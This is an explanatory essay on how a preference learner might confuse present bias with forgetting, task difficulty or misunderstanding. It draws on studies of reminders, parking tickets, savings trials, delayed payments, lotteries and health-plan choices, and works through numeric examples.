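The last row assumes that the customer doesn't foresee their own present bias. In a calibration of the full model, Ericson finds that assuming perfect memory biases estimates of present bias, because far fewer people act at the deadline when memory is imperfect.

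In the table, the learner can detect the mistake from the first day only because it knows how much effort the form takes. *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting from Task-Completion* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2023) describes a proof by Heidhues and Strack for tasks that have one deadline and that people remember. It shows that a learner who knows nothing about the effort involved can explain any rising rate of completion with any degree of present bias. The 28% and 45% in the last row could also come from a patient customer who finds the form more than $30 of trouble on 55% of days.

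Heidhues and Strack also prove that, without forgetting, the rate can't fall as the deadline approaches. A fall from 47% to 45% therefore suggests forgetting, but it could also come from a mixture of people. Suppose half of customers find forms easy and post them 80% of the time on the first day and 90% on the last, while the other half find them hard and post them 10% and then 20% of the time. The overall rate falls from 45% to 33%, because most of the customers left on the last day find forms hard.

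Heffetz and colleagues tested whether several deadlines would help. In their simulations, a person owes another penalty of 20 after each of days 20, 40 and 60, and the effort required varies daily. A patient person whose effort ranges up to about 1,485 acts at almost the same times as someone with β = 0.8 whose effort ranges up to about 1,090. Changing the assumed effort could not mask the effect of forgetting as completely, but they suspect that the remaining differences would usually be too small to detect in real data. When they made people forget faster, completion rates fell during the quiet periods between deadlines, but they point out that a mixture of different people could also cause this.

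### Trials of reminders

Heffetz and colleagues recommend changing something that affects only one possible cause. A reminder is a good candidate because it should not affect someone who already has the task in mind.

Karlan, McConnell and colleagues used reminders to study saving in *Getting to the Top of Mind*. They suggest that people always think about their everyday spending but sometimes overlook large future expenses, which can look exactly like present bias. For example, suppose a worker has $200 to last two months and must pay a $60 school fee in the second month. If they remember the fee, they spend $70 on themselves each month. If they overlook it, they spend $100 in the first month and have only $40 left for themselves in the second. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, a learner that assumes the worker remembered the fee will infer that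 they weight next month only 40% as much as this month.

Trials at three banks randomly assigned reminders to people who had recently opened savings accounts. The reminders made clients more likely to meet their savings commitments. Present bias alone would not predict this, since a reminder doesn't change the client's money or the account's terms. So some of what looked like impatience was probably inattention, though the trials did not measure each saver's present bias.

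In the later version of the paper, Karlan and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. They report that messages mentioning both the client's savings goal and the financial incentive worked particularly well. This fits the idea that clients had forgotten what they were saving for, but such messages may also be more persuasive. Extra reminders late in the period did not seem to have any further effect, and the researchers say their results do not fit neatly with existing explanations.

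### Whether a reminder adds pressure

A reminder can also make people feel pressured to act. Someone who remembers a parking ticket may pay it because a letter from the city worries them. A learner that attributed the letter's whole effect to memory would overestimate how often people forget.

One way to test for pressure is to change what the message says. *Forgetting and Heterogeneity in Task Delay* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2016) studied 6.6 million parking tickets that New York City issued to 2 million people. The letters varied because of a policy change and a field experiment, but their content made little difference, and the researchers conclude that they worked mostly as reminders. In the savings trials, whether a message mentioned gains or losses also made no significant difference.

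These comparisons make it less likely that particular wording pressured people into acting. They are weaker evidence against the pressure that any official letter creates, because people could tell from every version that the city had not forgotten their ticket. The city also varied the date of the letter, but this can't separate pressure from reminding, because an earlier letter makes both happen earlier. A better test would compare the letter with a neutral message that reminded people of the ticket without asking for payment, such as a survey question about parking. If the letter raised payments no more than the question did, pressure would probably explain little of the letter's effect.

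Reminders also affect some people less than others. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2022), in *Reminders Work, but for Whom?*, find a strong overall response to the timing of letters, but the people least likely to deal with tickets reacted least. These people paid substantial late penalties and disproportionately came from disadvantaged groups. They responded strongly to traditional incentives, so they were not indifferent to money. A learner that treated behaviour after a letter as a reliable guide to preferences would wrongly conclude that they didn't mind the penalties. They may have been short of cash when the letter came or may not have opened it.

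### Reminders that people expect

Ericson shows that expecting a reminder can encourage people to procrastinate and even make a present-biased person less likely to finish a task.

To see how, suppose that posting the refund form would be as bad as losing $14 if the customer does it today, or $19 if they do it tomorrow, the last day. The customer has a β of 0.6 but doesn't foresee that they will still be present-biased tomorrow. Posting the form today seems worth 0.6 × $30 − $14 = $4. Waiting would seem worth 0.6 × ($30 − $19) = $6.60 if they were certain to remember tomorrow, but with only a 50% chance of remembering, it seems worth $3.30. So without a reminder, they post the form today.

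If the customer knows that a reminder is coming, they wait. The next day, the refund seems worth only $18, less than the $19 of effort, so they never post the form. The promise of a reminder has cost them a net gain of $16, but an observer might take the ignored reminder as proof that they never wanted the refund. A trial meant to measure forgetting should therefore send its reminders unannounced.

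Present bias can also stop people from setting reminders. Ericson finds that people who don't foresee their own procrastination may not set one even when it would help them a great deal. Failing to set a reminder is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't care about the task.

### Difficulty mistaken for impatience

Present bias is one form of hyperbolic discounting, the strong impatience over short delays that the earlier models of temptation assumed. Economists usually contrast hyperbolic discounting with exponential discounting, in which each extra month of delay reduces a payment's value by the same percentage.

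*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) tested whether the hyperbolic pattern in how people value delayed payments might come from the difficulty of valuing them. Participants answered questions about delayed payments and also did tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. The pattern was nearly the same in both.

Suppose a $100 payment loses 4% of its value at each step, and the experimenter pays it immediately. It is worth $96 after one step and about $61 after twelve. Someone who finds this hard to work out might answer $85 and $70, both too close to the middle of the range. If each step were a month of delay, an economist would infer that the person discounts the future by 15% a month over one month but by only 3% a month over twelve. But the person isn't waiting for anything, so these answers can't reflect impatience.

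Two other results support the explanation. People whose choices were less consistent, or who were less sure of them, showed more of the hyperbolic pattern. The pattern also grew stronger when the researchers made the task more complicated.

Difficulty might even explain why someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. By then, the $100 is easy to value because it is available immediately, while the $110 is still delayed. Suppose someone is unsure how much a delay matters and treats any delayed payment as worth 85% of its amount. A month ahead, the payments seem worth $85 and $93.50, so the person chooses the $110. On day 30, the $100 seems worth $100 and the $110 still seems worth $93.50, so the person switches to the $100.

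Enke and colleagues' claim is about discount rates over money. It gives much less reason to doubt that someone who eats a doughnut on the way to a café is giving in to temptation, because nobody needs arithmetic to value a doughnut in front of them. A preference learner should therefore be wary of using choices between delayed payments to predict how someone will trade present pleasures against future ones.

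The tasks without delay could also help correct an estimate. If the person who answered $70 for a payment worth $61 also values $100 in twelve months at $70, a learner might guess that the delayed payment is really worth about $61 to them. That guess assumes that the person finds both questions equally hard and understands that one of them involves no delay.

### The dispute over attitudes to risk

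Critics have questioned a similar assumption in research on risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries and similar sure payments. One lottery gave a 10% chance of $25, and its "mirror" paid 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain.

People tend to overvalue small chances of winning in lotteries. They will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of $100, and also more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100, according to Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published research. With large chances, the pattern reverses. People also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes both tendencies, and economists often treat them as attitudes to risk.

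Oprea found both tendencies in the mirrors too, often just as strongly, although the mirrors involved no chance and no possibility of losing money. The people who showed them most with mirrors also tended to show them most with lotteries. If someone values the lottery at $4, a learner might infer that they treat a 10% chance as if it were 16%. But if they also value the mirror at $4, they have overvalued a guaranteed $2.50 by $1.50, which no attitude to risk can explain. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind the leading theories of risk comes from mistakes caused by complexity.

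Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed the results on a confusing experiment. They found that 75% of participants made errors on questions that checked their understanding of the task. These participants were also 5 to 10 times as likely as people in previous studies to break a basic rule of valuation, for example by valuing an option below one that was worse in every respect.

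Confusion of this kind can produce the pattern that prospect theory describes. Suppose a fifth of participants pick a random value between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50, and everyone else answers correctly. The average valuation is then $4.50 for the $2.50 mirror and $20.50 for a mirror worth $22.50. The group seems to overvalue small percentages and undervalue large ones, although no participant has that bias. If the same people answer lottery questions at random, their errors on the two tasks will also be correlated.

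The participants who probably understood the task are more informative. According to a revised version of the comment, they valued the mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. This suggests that real attitudes to risk remain when people aren't confused. It doesn't completely rule out difficulty, because someone can easily calculate 10% of $25 and still find it hard to decide what a 10% chance of $25 is worth to them.

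Oprea replied to an early draft that some of the criticisms refute claims he never made and that were not part of his argument for the influence of complexity. In a separate reply to Data Colada, he says it is "not quite right" to describe his paper as rejecting prospect theory. He argues that prospect theory describes how people behave, and that researchers have long been unclear about what causes that behaviour.

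Both sides accept that people value lotteries roughly as prospect theory describes, but they disagree about how much of this comes from difficulty. The reanalysis makes the original experiment much weaker evidence that difficulty accounts for a large share. The similar averages for lotteries and mirrors don't show that everyone's attitude to risk is a mistake. A participant who mistook the mirror for a lottery might value both at $4 because they enjoy long shots. A learner that attributed the extra $1.50 to difficulty would remove a real preference.

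The objection applies less directly to the work on delay, which also relied on people's confidence, their consistency and changes in complexity. But anyone who uses a mirror task to correct a person's choices should first check that the person understood the task.

### Measuring what people know and notice

Misunderstanding can also distort estimates of people's preferences from large financial decisions. Handel and Kolstad (2015) studied choices between health plans and found that accounting for measures of what people knew changed the estimate of how much they disliked risk.

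A learner that ignores people's mistaken beliefs can misread their choices as a dislike of risk. Suppose an employee can pay an extra $1,000 a year for a plan that covers everything. With the cheaper plan, they would have a 30% chance of a $2,000 bill, an average loss of $600. If they choose the expensive plan, a learner that assumes they know all this will infer that they would pay at least $400 a year above the average loss to avoid the risk. But if a survey shows that the employee thought the bill would be $3,500, the average loss they expected was $1,050, so even someone indifferent to risk would have chosen the expensive plan.

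The learner could also make the opposite error. An employee who thought the bill would be only $500 might choose the cheaper plan despite disliking risk, and the learner would wrongly infer that the employee doesn't mind risk. In either case, the learner could find out more by asking a few factual questions than by observing many more years of plan choices.

People's confidence in their own decisions is another useful measure. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber measured how unsure people were about choices involving delay. They found that this uncertainty helps explain why people often seem very impatient and why their choices between delayed payments can be inconsistent. People who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. A learner could therefore give less weight to choices that people were unsure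 about. But following expert advice doesn't prove the original choice was wrong, since someone who is unsure may simply defer to experts.

Confidence can also fail to reveal forgetting, since someone who doesn't remember restaurant A may be completely sure that they want to go to B. Memory tests can help in such cases. *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* reports that people remembered immediate rewards better than delayed ones, and that those with a larger gap in memory also, to some extent, favoured immediate rewards more in their choices. General memory ability predicted this bias less consistently. It was related to the bias in one version of a working-memory test but not in a harder version. The researchers conclude that people store information about immediate rewards better, and that inattention or generally poor memory is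 not the cause.

For example, a rich meal might be worth 5 in the evening but −3 the next morning, while a lighter one is worth 3 and has no later effect. The lighter meal is better overall, by 3 to 2. A diner who remembers only half of the bad mornings will value the rich meal at 3.5 and keep ordering it. An observer who assumes perfect memory must conclude that the diner weights the next morning less than two-thirds as much as the evening. Keeping a diary of how they felt each morning could change what the diner orders, but it would have little effect on someone who really cared less about mornings.

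Response times could also help separate forgetting from taste. Suppose the diner who visits A on 35% of evenings takes about two seconds to decide when only B comes to mind and about six seconds when both do. If 40% of the decisions are slow, and the diner goes to A after 88% of those, the data suggest that the diner remembers A on 40% of evenings and prefers it to B. If all the decisions are slow, the diner probably considers A every evening and prefers B.

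This would work only if the learner knew why some decisions took longer. People may also hesitate because they are tired or because two options seem almost equally good, and they may decide quickly out of habit even when they remember every option. A record of what they looked at is also ambiguous, since a diner who never opens A's menu may have forgotten the restaurant or may know the menu by heart. The learner would first need to compare these signals with the diner's own reports of which restaurants had come to mind.
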